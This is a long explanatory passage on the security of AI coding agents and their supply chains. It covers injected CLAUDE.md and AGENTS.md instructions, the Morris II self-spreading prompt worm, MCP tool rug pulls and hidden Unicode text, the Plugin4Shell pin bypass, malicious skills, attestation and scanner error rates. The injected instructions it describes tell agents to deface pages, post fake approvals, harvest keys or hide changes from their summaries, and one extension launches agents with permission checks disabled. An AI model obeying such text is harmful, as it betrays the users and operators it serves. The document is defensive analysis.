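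In an earlier attack, Claude Code twice refused to follow injected instructions. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), an analysis by the company Pillar Security, describes a campaign against six open-source projects in February 2026. The attacker, probably a person directing an AI model, had already taken over the repository of Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Another targeted project used Claude Code to review changes proposed by outsiders. The attacker proposed a change that replaced the project's whole `CLAUDE.md` with instructions to deface its front page, commit unauthorized changes and post a fake approval. Claude Code identified the injection and posted a warning within 82 seconds. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again with the instructions reworded as a "consistency policy", and Claude Code refused those too.

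Two refusals are too few to establish a success rate, and the circumstances favoured the defence more than in Forever's case. The attacker asked for open vandalism, and the new `CLAUDE.md` arrived as part of a change that Claude Code was meant to inspect. Forever's file was already in place and asked for something an employer might plausibly want. An operator can likewise have a reviewer see every edit to an instruction file before any agent loads it as trusted guidance.

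A model's caution also covers only what passes through the model. After the Trivy break-in, the same attacker published an altered Trivy extension for code editors. The extension started up to five coding agents in the background, with their permission checks turned off, and gave them a long prompt telling them to collect passwords and keys. Pillar found no sign of stolen data where a later version of the prompt would have put it, so there may be few victims.

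Some files in a project folder can run an attacker's code without any model being involved. Google Cloud describes a fake coding challenge whose editor settings caused hidden code to download and run once someone opened the folder. An analyst at Google's subsidiary Mandiant confirmed that the file was malicious after security scanners had missed it for several days. Google links it to a known group of attackers.

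Malicious code can also plant instruction files. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a laboratory demonstration in which a compromised code library checked whether Codex was running it. If so, the library wrote an `AGENTS.md` with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of the summary. A reviewer who approved the project's own instruction file would not have seen this one, because it did not exist until the agent built the program.

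### Instructions that spread between agents

The agents so far were the last stop for the hostile text. But agents also write emails, wiki pages and code that other agents read. Yang and colleagues call the resulting cycle a "viral agent loop" and express one turn of it as follows:

```
Invoke(Ag_A, P) —writes→ Δ_env   and   Retrieve(Ag_B) ∋ Δ_env ⊇ P
```

Agent A takes in a text P and acts on it. The action leaves something new in the environment, Δ_env, which contains P. Agent B later retrieves Δ_env and takes in P too. If B does the same as A, the cycle continues with a third agent. The copying inside MemoryDojo's memory systems is the same loop with a single agent, which acts as A in one session and B in the next.

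The standard demonstration is Morris II, named after the 1988 internet worm. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi sent an email assistant a message instructing it to leak information from its context and to include the same instructions in the emails it sent. Assistants that received those emails could then do the same. This was a laboratory experiment, first published in 2024, on models that are now several generations old.

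Yang and colleagues conclude that patching cannot stop such a worm, since it exploits obedience rather than a fault in the code. That is true of software patches, but a defence can stop an outbreak without being perfect. Suppose each affected agent's output reaches n other agents on average, and each of those obeys the text and passes it on with probability p. Each affected agent then produces n × p new ones on average, and the text dies out in the long run if this number is below 1. If n is 20, each affected agent produces 2 new ones when p is 10%, but 0.8 when p is 4%. Memory complicates this calculation because a stored copy gives the text another chance in every later session. Limiting how many people an agent can write to without approval lowers n, whatever the model does.

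The worms that have reached coding agents in the wild spread by older methods than prompt injection. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes one called Miasma, which planted the same malicious program in seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. The files ran the program automatically when a developer opened a copied project or installed its packages. Training models to resist injected instructions would not have slowed Miasma, because it did not depend on a model following them.

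## Pinning, signing and attestation

A program can detect that a file has changed without understanding what the file does. If a developer's machine had stored a hash of every approved configuration file and blocked any configuration file that didn't match, the files that Miasma planted would not have run, however ordinary they looked.

Pinning means accepting only one exact version of a component, usually identified by a cryptographic hash. Signatures, build provenance and attestation (a signed, checkable statement about a component or the machine running it) serve related purposes. Each of these proves something narrower than safety, though people often take it as evidence that a component is safe.

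| Technique | What a successful check shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash pin | The contents are the ones someone approved | The reviewer missed something, or the component fetches more material later |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed these contents | The key holder is hostile, or a thief has the key |
| Build provenance | A named build service made the file from a named source | The source, or something the build used, was malicious |
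| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip started particular software | The software is harmful, or passes on harmful data |
| Model identity test | The answers resemble those of a reference model | The provider substitutes another model only some of the time |

### Pinning a tool definition

Suppose the travel company's MCP server also offers a tool that buys tickets. A reviewer reads its definition on 1 June and approves it. The client cannot simply hash the text as it arrived, because JSON, the format MCP uses, allows the same data to be written with different spacing or with the fields in another order. It first has to put the definition into a fixed form. A published method called RFC 8785 does this by sorting the fields by name, removing optional spaces and writing numbers and characters in one set way:

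```json
{"description":"Book a flight after the user approves the price.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"fare_id":{"type":"string"}},"required":["fare_id"],"type":"object"},"name":"book_flight"}
```

The client computes the SHA-256 hash of this line and stores it with the server's address and the tool's name. Whenever it fetches the tool list again, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

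| Date | What the server sends | Hash | What the client does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The definition above | 4be1…90c7 | Stores the hash after approval |
| 5 June | The same definition with its fields in another order | 4be1…90c7 | Offers the tool to the model |
| 9 June | The same definition with "before" in place of "after" | d26f…13aa | Withholds the tool and asks the reviewer |

The new word might lead the model to pay before asking. The client doesn't need to detect that effect, and it would have responded the same way to a corrected spelling mistake.

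The comparison has to use the tool list the client is about to give the model. A hostile operator then gains nothing by showing the reviewer a cleaner definition, because the agent's copy won't match the approved hash. But an honest operator who words a tool differently for administrators and ordinary users needs a separate approval for each version.

MCP does not require any of these measures. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that the protocol ties a user's approval to the tool's name, so a server can keep the name and change everything else. Phones ask for approval again when an updated app requests new permissions, and the paper recommends that clients do the same when the hash of a tool's definition changes. It also recommends identifying each tool by its server as well as its name. Otherwise, a hostile server could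 offer a tool called `read_file` and receive calls meant for the application's own file reader.

Hashing alone does not solve the problem of hidden text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a block of "tag" characters that most programs do not display but a model may be able to read. If an operator adds an instruction in these characters after approval, the hash changes and the client detects it. But if the instruction was there from the start, the reviewer sees only the visible text, and the client pins the hidden text along with it. The approval screen therefore needs to reveal or reject these characters before anyone approves the definition.

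### What the hash does not cover

The travel company could change what `book_flight` does without changing its definition, so the hash would still match. It could rewrite the server's code to copy card numbers, much as the publisher of postmark-mcp copied emails. It could put an instruction to the model in the fare conditions returned with a booking. If the definition tells the agent to consult a page of booking rules, the company could edit that page.

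When a server runs locally, the employer can close part of this gap by pinning the server's package and its dependencies. The package may still load more code while running. *MCP-38* describes a server that fetches its main code from a content delivery network, a set of machines that distribute copies of files. An attacker who breaks into that network can replace those files without changing the pinned package. To prevent this, the employer would have to pin each file the server loads while running or stop it from loading any.

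Nobody can pin the replies this way, because a flight search that always returned the same fares would be useless. A client can require replies to follow an agreed format, which would catch a missing price but not a false one.

The description may also have been wrong at approval. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) studies tools whose code does not match their descriptions. It advises application builders to compare the two before a model sees the tool, and to disable or demote any that don't match. A client using a remote server can't make this comparison because it can observe only what the tool returns, not the code.

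### Signed tool definitions

A hash comparison detects changes to a definition but does not show who wrote the original. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signatures to MCP to establish authorship. In its Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the provider signs each definition, including its version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key, which it might receive with the application or from a trusted key directory, and rejects the tool if the check fails.

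The client then looks up the last approved definition. It asks the user for approval if the tool is new, if its version number has risen, or if its contents have changed under the same version number. If the version is older, the client logs a warning without asking for approval, and blocks the tool only if the operator's policy requires it. Blocking older versions is wise, because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, and an attacker may want to roll the agent back to it.

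The signature protects against impostors but not against a rug pull by the provider, who holds the key and can sign the malicious definition too. The stored hash and the renewed request for approval protect against rug pulls, and a client could add both without signatures. This protection also depends on users reading what they approve, and people who see a prompt after every routine update may stop doing so.

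ETDI is also meant to cover the server's code. A definition can include a hash of the server's interface contract, which formally describes the requests the server accepts and the replies it gives. Any change to the contract then requires a new version and a new approval. But this check could miss the attack that Bhatt and colleagues use to illustrate rug pulls. A user approves a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which downloads a picture and sets it as the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider alters the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them, but still calls it version 1.0. The tool's requests and replies could stay the same, and so could both hashes. The permissions in the signed definition would help only if some other program enforced them.

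The three designers published working code for ETDI in 2025, but MCP did not adopt its central checks. In March 2026, *MCP-38* still listed unsigned definitions and the lack of hash pinning among the protocol's weaknesses.

### Signed agent cards

Agent2Agent, the standard through which agents ask other agents for help, lets an agent's operator sign its agent card but doesn't require it. The operator puts the card into the same fixed form as in the example above, signs it and attaches the signature.

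In the Lisbon example, a valid signature would show that the hotel chain issued the card and that nobody had altered it since. How far the employee's agent can rely on the signature depends on where it got the hotel chain's public key. If it took the key from the website that supplied the card, anyone who had broken into the site could have replaced both. The signature covers only the card, and the hotel chain can change its agent's model, instructions or suppliers at any time without issuing a new card.

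### What catalogues and package formats require

To publish under a name in the official MCP registry, a publisher must log in to the GitHub account that the name refers to or prove control of the corresponding web domain. If the server is distributed as a package, the package must include the server's registered name, so that people cannot list someone else's work as their own. Each entry must give an exact version instead of a range, and the publisher cannot edit a version after publishing it.

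The registry requires a SHA-256 hash only for MCP bundles, which are downloadable archives containing a local server, and it leaves the client to check the file against the hash. For other packages, users depend on the safeguards of npm, PyPI or whichever registry holds the files. The entry for a remote server gives an address. None of this pins the tool definitions that a server will send.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Vercel and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, published Agent Plugins 1.0. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes it as a vendor-neutral specification for packaging skills and MCP server settings in one folder. A reviewer can examine and hash that folder as a single unit. The hash would cover the skills' text and the address of any remote server, but not what that server returns.

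Following a packaging standard also does not make a skill's contents harmless. The same article describes a study, posted a day before the specification, that tested 2,826 adversarial skill files on two coding agents. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72–74% on Qwen Code. Pinning one of those skills would only ensure that every user got the same malicious file.

### Plugin4Shell

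Coding agents often install plugins from Git repositories. Git stores a project as a series of snapshots called commits, each identified by a 40-character hash. A marketplace can pin a plugin by writing the hash of a reviewed commit into its catalogue, but this is optional. Red Hat (2026) warned that Claude Code plugin updates came with no version pin or content hash, so reinstalling a plugin fetched whatever was in the repository at that moment. This warning applies to catalogue entries without a pin. GitHub added the option to pin plugins to an exact commit in version 1.0.70-0 of Copilot's command-line tool.

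In September 2026 AIR published a way around these pins, which it called Plugin4Shell. It worked as follows:

1. A reviewer approves a plugin at a particular commit, and the marketplace writes that commit's hash into its catalogue.
2. An attacker gets control of the plugin's repository, for example by stealing a maintainer's password. The attacker creates a branch, which is a named line of development whose contents can change, and uses the 40-character hash as its name. The branch contains different code, and the attacker makes it the repository's default.
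3. The agent downloads the repository and tells Git to check out the pinned hash, meaning to place that version's files in the working folder.
4. Git finds a branch with that name as well as a commit with that hash, and it chooses the branch.
5. The agent installs the files without confirming which commit they came from. It reports a successful installation of the pinned version.

The attacker did not have to break or forge a hash, because the agents used the hash to find the code but did not check that the code they received matched it. According to The Next Web, this can be fixed with about one line of code that runs after the checkout, gets the current commit from Git, and stops if it isn't the pinned one.

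Gemini CLI had a related flaw. It fetched the correct commit and then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's label for whatever it fetched last. If the repository's default branch was also called `FETCH_HEAD`, Git checked out that branch instead.

Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the attacker's code could replace a harmless installed plugin without the victim clicking on anything. That code would then run with the employee's own access to files and company systems.

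AIR's headline figure of millions of affected agents probably reflects how many people use the four products. Far fewer agents probably had a plugin that an attacker could exploit. AIR says that GitHub refuses branch names that look like commit hashes, so the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot needed a plugin kept on another host. The Gemini CLI variant did not have this limitation. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace, which it says was unaffected. AIR's claim that the flaw existed is well supported, since OpenAI's public changelog for Codex includes an entry headed "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts".

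AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. *Plugin4Shell* (Digital Matters, 2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic released version 2.1.179 on 16 June and confirmed the fix to AIR the next day | Fixed, though the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | OpenAI added the check in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | Fixed |
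| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix when AIR published on 17 September | No fix found |
| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch a product it was retiring | Unfixed, with most users directed to Antigravity CLI |

Copilot's users are in the most awkward position because GitHub's documentation described a pinned installation as unaffected by branch changes, but the product's changelog didn't show that it had begun to verify the commit. Until Copilot does so, users can limit who may add plugin sources and compare the installed commit with the pin themselves.

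The Hacker News reported on 18 September that the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier that public catalogues give to a known vulnerability, and that none of the vendors had issued a security notice. Many companies find outdated software by looking up CVE numbers, so their tools would have had no basis for flagging an old copy of Claude Code.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages

Plugin4Shell worked because a client skipped a check, but attackers can also succeed when a client performs every check correctly. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages belonging to TanStack, a popular family of web-development libraries. The malicious versions had valid SLSA provenance.

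TanStack's maintainers published an account of how this happened. The attacker proposed a change to the project from a separate copy of it. An automatic job ran code from the proposal, and that code left poisoned files in a build cache, which stores files for later jobs to reuse. When the project's release job next ran, it loaded the poisoned files, and they took the job's short-lived credential for publishing to npm from the machine's memory. The attacker used that credential to publish the packages without needing a maintainer's password.

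An agent that checked the provenance would have learned, correctly, that TanStack's own release process, running on the project's main branch, had produced the package, but the provenance record did not list what the attacker had put in the cache.

Provenance is still useful despite the attack. SLSA level 3 requires that no build be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, so a build service that enforced this rule would have blocked this route. Provenance also exposes a package that somebody built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password. But it cannot show that the code is harmless, and a policy of installing anything with valid provenance would have allowed these packages. A lockfile that pinned an earlier version would have kept them out.

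*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes the same limit for MCP servers. In the arrangement it examines, the publisher signs each release, and the agent's host pins the publisher's key and accepts any later release with a valid signature from that key. If the publisher unknowingly moves to a compromised version of a dependency, the signature covers that version too. Local servers make this worse because the host usually keeps one copy running for the whole session, so hidden code can see the inputs of every call to that server. It could, for instance, take a passport number from one call and send it out with another.

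### Attestation for remote servers

A client has no file to pin when it uses a remote server, but it can demand a signed statement about the server before connecting. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a system, already in production, that admits a server only if it presents a valid "clearance assertion" and then restricts it to an approved list of tools. The system records events in a log where each entry includes a hash of the previous one, which makes later tampering visible. It cannot yet revoke an assertion or check that it is recent, so a server that turned malicious after clearance could keep presenting the same valid assertion.

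Hardware-backed attestation gives fresher evidence. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that is meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's operator. Intel and AMD build this feature into server processors, and NVIDIA into some of its AI chips. A check has four steps:

1. When the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads.
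2. The client sends the server a random number.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. Including the number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
4. The client verifies the signature and compares the measurement with an approved value. It then sends its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.

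Attestation extends hash pinning to a computer the client does not control. If the travel company rewrote the code behind `search_flights`, the measurement would change and the client could refuse to connect. Two MCP calls in one task may go to different machines, so the client would need to check each machine it reached.

A measurement is useful only if someone knows what software it stands for. Apple publishes the server software for Private Cloud Compute, which runs larger AI models for iPhones and Macs, for inspection and lists the measurements in a public log. Devices won't send data to a server whose measurement is not on the log. A small company offering an MCP server would have to publish its code in a similar way or pay an auditor to examine it, which is probably a greater obstacle than the loss of speed. In 2024, researchers at Phala Network, which sells this kind of computing,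 found that the slowdown for language models on NVIDIA's H100 chip was below 7% for typical requests and close to zero for large models and long texts.

Attestation also does not cover information from outside the protected environment. A flight server running exactly the approved code will still pass on an airline's wrong fare or an instruction injected into the airline's baggage rules.

A more basic difficulty is that attestation's reliability depends on who has physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory, they extracted the keys that Intel machines use for attestation. Someone with such a key can produce convincing reports about software that isn't running. On AMD machines they recovered cryptographic keys in use inside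 the protected environment, but not AMD's attestation key. The need for physical access rules out most outside criminals, but not necessarily the operator of a remote server, who is the party a client needs protection from in a rug pull. Attestation is more convincing when the machines belong to a large cloud company with little interest in helping the operator cheat.

### Testing which model an interface serves

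Few model providers offer customers hardware attestation, so outsiders have developed statistical tests that use only the model's answers. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the tests compare many answers from the provider with many from a copy of the model that the tester trusts.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published one such test in 2024. It measures the distance between two sets of answers with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy:

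```
D² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]
```

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the provider, k scores how similar two answers are, and E is the average. If both sets come from the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the two sets as within them, and D² is close to zero. To decide whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones.

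With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected altered versions of a model, such as compressed ones, with a median success rate of 77%. Using 25 prompts requires about 250 short answers, which costs little. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Compression to save memory or a small programming error could cause such differences, so they do not prove that the companies were cheating. Whatever the cause, a customer's own tests on the released weights may not apply to the service.

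A provider that substituted a cheaper model for only some requests would be much harder to catch. If a share q of the answers comes from the substitute, D falls to q times its full value, and the number of answers needed rises roughly in proportion to 1/q². For a 10% share, the tester would need about 25,000 answers instead of 250. In 2025 Will Cai and colleagues found that tests based on text alone were poor at detecting this kind of random substitution and at detecting compressed models. A dishonest provider might also recognize the test prompts and answer them with the genuine model.

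Customers of closed models have no trusted copy for comparison, but they can check whether a model has changed since approval by comparing its current answers with its earlier ones. Some interfaces also return log probabilities, numbers that show how likely the model rated each possible next word or word fragment. In 2025 Timothée Chauvin and colleagues showed that tracking these numbers for a single fragment of output could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. An employer could afford to run this test every hour if the interface provides the numbers. The test could detect a change in the model, but not show whether the change matters for booking travel.

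### Pinning and security fixes

Pinning a version blocks a supplier's fixes as well as malicious updates, and many of ClawHub's skills already use package versions with known vulnerabilities. But installing every release as soon as it comes out would have brought in the malicious TanStack packages.

Many teams compromise by waiting a few days before accepting a new release, in the hope that someone else will find any malware first. A simple model shows when this makes sense. Let a be the expected loss from malicious code if the employer installs a release immediately, and b the expected loss from each day without the fixes it contains. If the chance that malware is still undiscovered falls exponentially, with an average time to discovery of τ days, the expected loss after a delay of d days is

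```
L(d) = a·e^(−d/τ) + b·d
```

and the best delay is

```
d* = τ · ln(a / (b·τ))     if a > b·τ, otherwise 0
```

Suppose a is €1,000, b is €50 and it takes one day on average to discover malware. The best delay is then about three days. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw that the release fixes, b might be €2,000, and the employer should update immediately.

The delay helps less when discovery is slow. The altered Paperclip skills, for example, stayed up for three weeks. With τ at 21 days and the other figures unchanged, b·τ is €1,050 and the formula gives a delay of zero. The malicious skills would be just as dangerous to install, but waiting a few days would reduce the danger too little, so somebody would have to read the new version instead.

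Pinning also delays security fixes more for some components than for others. A remote server's operator can repair its code without changing the tool definition, so strictly pinning the definition blocks few of them. A pinned package keeps its flaws until someone updates the pin, though update programs can propose the lockfile edit automatically.

Plugin4Shell shows the risk of freezing an agent's version and making exceptions only for announced security fixes. Trent recommends turning off automatic updates where an agent does not fully verify what it installs. This is sensible for plugins, but Claude Code's users needed to update Claude Code itself. A company that had frozen the agent's version and was watching the release notes for security fixes would have seen no reason to install that update, version 2.1.179.

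## Scanning and sandbox testing

Few companies have the staff to read every new version of every component, so companies and marketplaces leave most of this review to programs called scanners. A scanner can search a component's files for suspicious patterns, have a language model read them, or run the component in isolation and record what it does.

### How scanners examine a component

Suppose the employer in the Lisbon example is considering a skill that files expense claims. The skill's folder contains a `SKILL.md` file, which holds the instructions, and a script that uploads receipts to an accounting service.

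Pattern matching searches the files, without running them, for text or code common in malicious programs, such as a command that downloads a file and runs it. Another check looks up each file's hash in a database of known malware. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service, also passes files to about 70 antivirus engines. These checks are fast and inexpensive, but an upload command looks much the same whether it sends the receipts to the accounting service or to a thief, and a hash lookup finds nothing if nobody has reported the file. Antivirus engines also often have little to examine. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found code files in only about 10% of the skills on ClawHub.

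A language model can compare the skill's stated purpose with what its instructions and script would do. For example, it might flag an expense skill that reads saved passwords, since it has no reason to do so. VirusTotal offers this kind of analysis through Code Insight, which judges a skill by what it does rather than by its claimed purpose, according to the company's *Code Insight + OpenClaw skill packages* (2026). But a model can give different verdicts on the same skill, and a skill can include text written to make the model classify it as safe.

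A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the scanner runs the component with dummy files and fake passwords. The scanner records which files the component opens, what it tries to send over the network and what it returns. This can reveal where the receipts go even if the script disguises the address. However, the scanner records only what happens during the test, so a script that waits a month or acts only when it detects a real user will appear harmless.

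With a remote MCP server, the employer can only call the tools and examine the replies.

### Error rates

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) tests scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. It also introduces a system that combines pattern matching, a sandbox and a language model.

| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, default settings | 91% | 33 of 60 |
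| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 85% | 40 of 60 |
| The researchers' combined system | 85% | 5 of 60 |

Adding a small language model, Qwen3:8B, made Cisco's scanner worse on both measures. A stronger model might have helped.

In the combined system's sandbox, an agent reads the skill and tries its safer steps. When it reaches a dangerous step, such as sending out a password, it skips the step and records the command. The system then checks whether the command came from the skill's own files, because an agent's remark that it refused to send a password does not prove that the skill requested it. Each suspicious pattern gets a score e of up to 100, and the total is

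```
S = min(100, e_max + 0.1 · (sum of the other scores) + bonus)
```

Independent pieces of evidence add a bonus of up to 15 points. Without this bonus, two patterns scoring 70 and 40 give a combined score of 74, so many weak signs cannot easily outweigh one strong one. The researchers did not test how sensitive the results are to these weights.

Sandbox evidence improved detection the most. Using the same language model throughout, the developers got an F1 score of 0.70 when the model read only the skill's contents, 0.85 when they added the sandbox record, and 0.89 when they also added pattern matching. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malicious skills found with the share of alarms that are correct. The developers were testing their own system, and one of them works at a company, Jiffy Labs. The test included only 60 harmless skills, so the true rate of false alarms could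 plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 18%.

False alarms matter more in a real catalogue, where malicious skills are rare. If a share m of the skills is malicious, and the scanner flags a share r of those and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of its alarms that are correct is

```
r·m / (r·m + f·(1 − m))
```

At the rates above, in a catalogue of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, Cisco's default scanner would flag 91 malicious skills and about 5,400 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to examine about 60 flagged skills to find each malicious one. The combined system would reduce that to about 11, but it would miss 15 of the 100 malicious skills.

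### How far scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills, using results from 31 May 2026. NVIDIA's SkillSpector mainly assesses a skill's instructions and the powers it asks for. The last column covers the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review judged malicious.

| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share flagged among the 206 |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.8% | 72.8% |
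| Pattern matching | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 6.8% |

At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. A marketplace would therefore lose about half its catalogue if it blocked every skill with at least one flag, and almost nothing if it required all three.

Part of this disagreement arises because SkillSpector flagged about six times as many skills as VirusTotal, so their lists could not have matched closely. The comparison between VirusTotal and pattern matching is more informative because they flagged similar numbers. Their lists shared 586 skills, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

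A SkillSpector flag also doesn't necessarily mean that a skill is malicious. SkillSpector gave its highest risk score to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files through their existing login. ClawHub's review passed the skill because this is its stated purpose.

The 206 verdicts are a weak standard for judging the scanners. The language model that made them, nearly always GPT-5.5, had the scanners' results as input, so VirusTotal's high share may partly reflect how heavily the model weighted VirusTotal's results. Staff at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA wrote the study. In an academic comparison of five scanners on 27,111 skills from Vercel's directory, Holzbauer and colleagues also found low agreement. Scanners that used language models or behavioural rules of thumb flagged far more skills than the others.

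Adding scanners does not help if they all miss the same kind of attack. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) hid malicious instructions in the teaching images of 36 skill packages and kept the text harmless. Five public scanners flagged at most 11.1% of the packages, and most of their alerts concerned material that was also in the clean versions. An agent that can read images could still follow the hidden instructions.

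### Malicious skills in marketplaces

Surveys of skills differ widely on how many are malicious, largely because they use different samples and standards of proof. Truong-Le and colleagues describe a study in which Liu and colleagues screened skills automatically, ran the suspicious ones in isolated containers and had two researchers review the results. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* covers a smaller sample from ClawHub and Vercel's directory. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the antivirus company ESET examined far more skills.

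| Survey | Skills examined | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%), by automated review |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 malicious payloads (about 1.9%) |
| ESET | 900,000 | More than 3,000 (about 0.3%) |

Snyk also found that 13.4% of the skills it examined had at least one critical security issue, about seven times the share with a confirmed malicious payload. Using the larger figure as a count of attacks would greatly overstate them. ESET, which like Snyk sells security products, reported that the number of skills it blocked rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during the first half of 2026. That increase may reflect better detection and a growing supply of skills as well as more attacks.

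In October 2026 VirusTotal published an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills, the third part of a series on malicious skills. People and marketplaces chose what to submit, so the sample can't show how common malicious skills are in any catalogue. A separate VirusTotal post that month, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), refers to that analysis. The finding in its title means a human reviewer may approve a skill without seeing everything the agent will read.

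Screening has not kept malicious skills out of ClawHub. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found new ones arriving between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawHub's own review were the main checks. Some used the agent to carry out financial schemes. Such skills can evade malware detection because they don't have to contain a conventional malicious program. These findings don't show what share of malicious uploads the checks stopped.

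### MCP-SandboxScan

An MCP server can do harm without being malicious. Suppose a web page persuades an agent to ask an honest file-reading tool for a stored password. If the tool returns it, the password enters the model's context, and the agent might then send it elsewhere. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, built a program to find tools that expose information in this way. They now call it SandScope, and it works as follows:

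1. It plants unique marker values in a folder of files and in environment variables, the settings a program inherits from its computer, which often include access keys.
2. It starts the server and requests its list of tools.
3. It chooses tools that look safe to call, skipping any whose names or descriptions suggest deleting, writing or running things. It fills in their inputs automatically, using another marker for text and the location of a planted file where the tool expects one.
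4. It searches the replies for the markers, including versions disguised with simple encodings.
5. If a marker appears in text that a model would read, it reports where the marker came from.

SandScope records signs of network activity separately. It can run some tools inside WebAssembly, a format that lets it grant access only to chosen files and settings. It runs other servers unmodified, and testers need to put a separate sandbox around any they don't trust.

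SandScope found 16 of 18 planted problems in 30 small test programs and raised no false alarms on the 12 harmless ones. The two problems it missed imitated malware contacting its controller, and their output contained nothing that SandScope could match.

Popular real servers were harder to test. Out of 100 code repositories, SandScope completed a basic scan of only 35. Most of the others failed to build, start or complete the opening exchange of messages. SandScope then tested 33 of the 35 more deeply and found markers in the output of 12. In one case, a tool returned a planted environment value, which in real use could have been an access key. In another, an error message repeated an invalid name that SandScope had supplied, which is usually harmless. The 12 cases therefore need investigation before any can be confirmed as vulnerabilities.

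SandScope also compared the tools' descriptions of their network use with what it observed. Four of the 33 servers showed network activity that their descriptions did not suggest, though SandScope may have misread some of the descriptions. Another 14 declared network use that the test did not trigger. Tan and colleagues warn that finding no leak does not prove there is none, because a tool may need a real account or a longer conversation before it exposes anything, and encrypting or summarizing the data would hide the markers.

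### TrojanPony

On 26 November 2026, AIR reported a campaign it called TrojanPony. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills since July. The copies kept the original functions but included a genuine, validly signed update program for the text editor Notepad++, which had been renamed. When the program ran, it loaded a malicious code library from the same folder. The library made Windows' built-in antivirus ignore certain folders, then installed a trojan that could fetch other programs, including one that stole credentials.

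On the day of AIR's report, Vercel's directory still listed one of the malicious skills, with three independent security audits all marked as passed.

Several common checks would have found little. A signature check would have correctly identified Notepad++'s updater as genuine. A hash lookup would have found no record of the malicious files, because nobody had submitted them to VirusTotal, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026). The attacker had also padded recent versions of the library to between 8 and 16 MB, which makes encrypted contents stand out less. A sandbox could have recorded the change to the antivirus settings, but only if it ran Windows. ThreatRoundup advises a much cruder rule that would also have worked, which is to treat any skill that ships a Windows program or code library as a red flag.

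The files that passed an audit may also differ from the ones a user installs. An audit page for another skill on skills.sh (2026), Vercel's directory, lists the checks made, the date and the commit examined. The directory's usual installation command does not specify a commit, so someone who installs the skill months later may get a version the auditor never examined. If the files behind the TrojanPony listing changed after its audits, the passes could have been correct at the time.

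AIR counted 487 public repositories with the attacker's files, but 413 of these were surviving copies of the malicious skills, so the total is a poor measure of how many people installed one. AIR sells protection against this kind of attack, but the malware-tracking project abuse.ch also lists the malware itself, under the name MopsStealer.

### The agent as a last check

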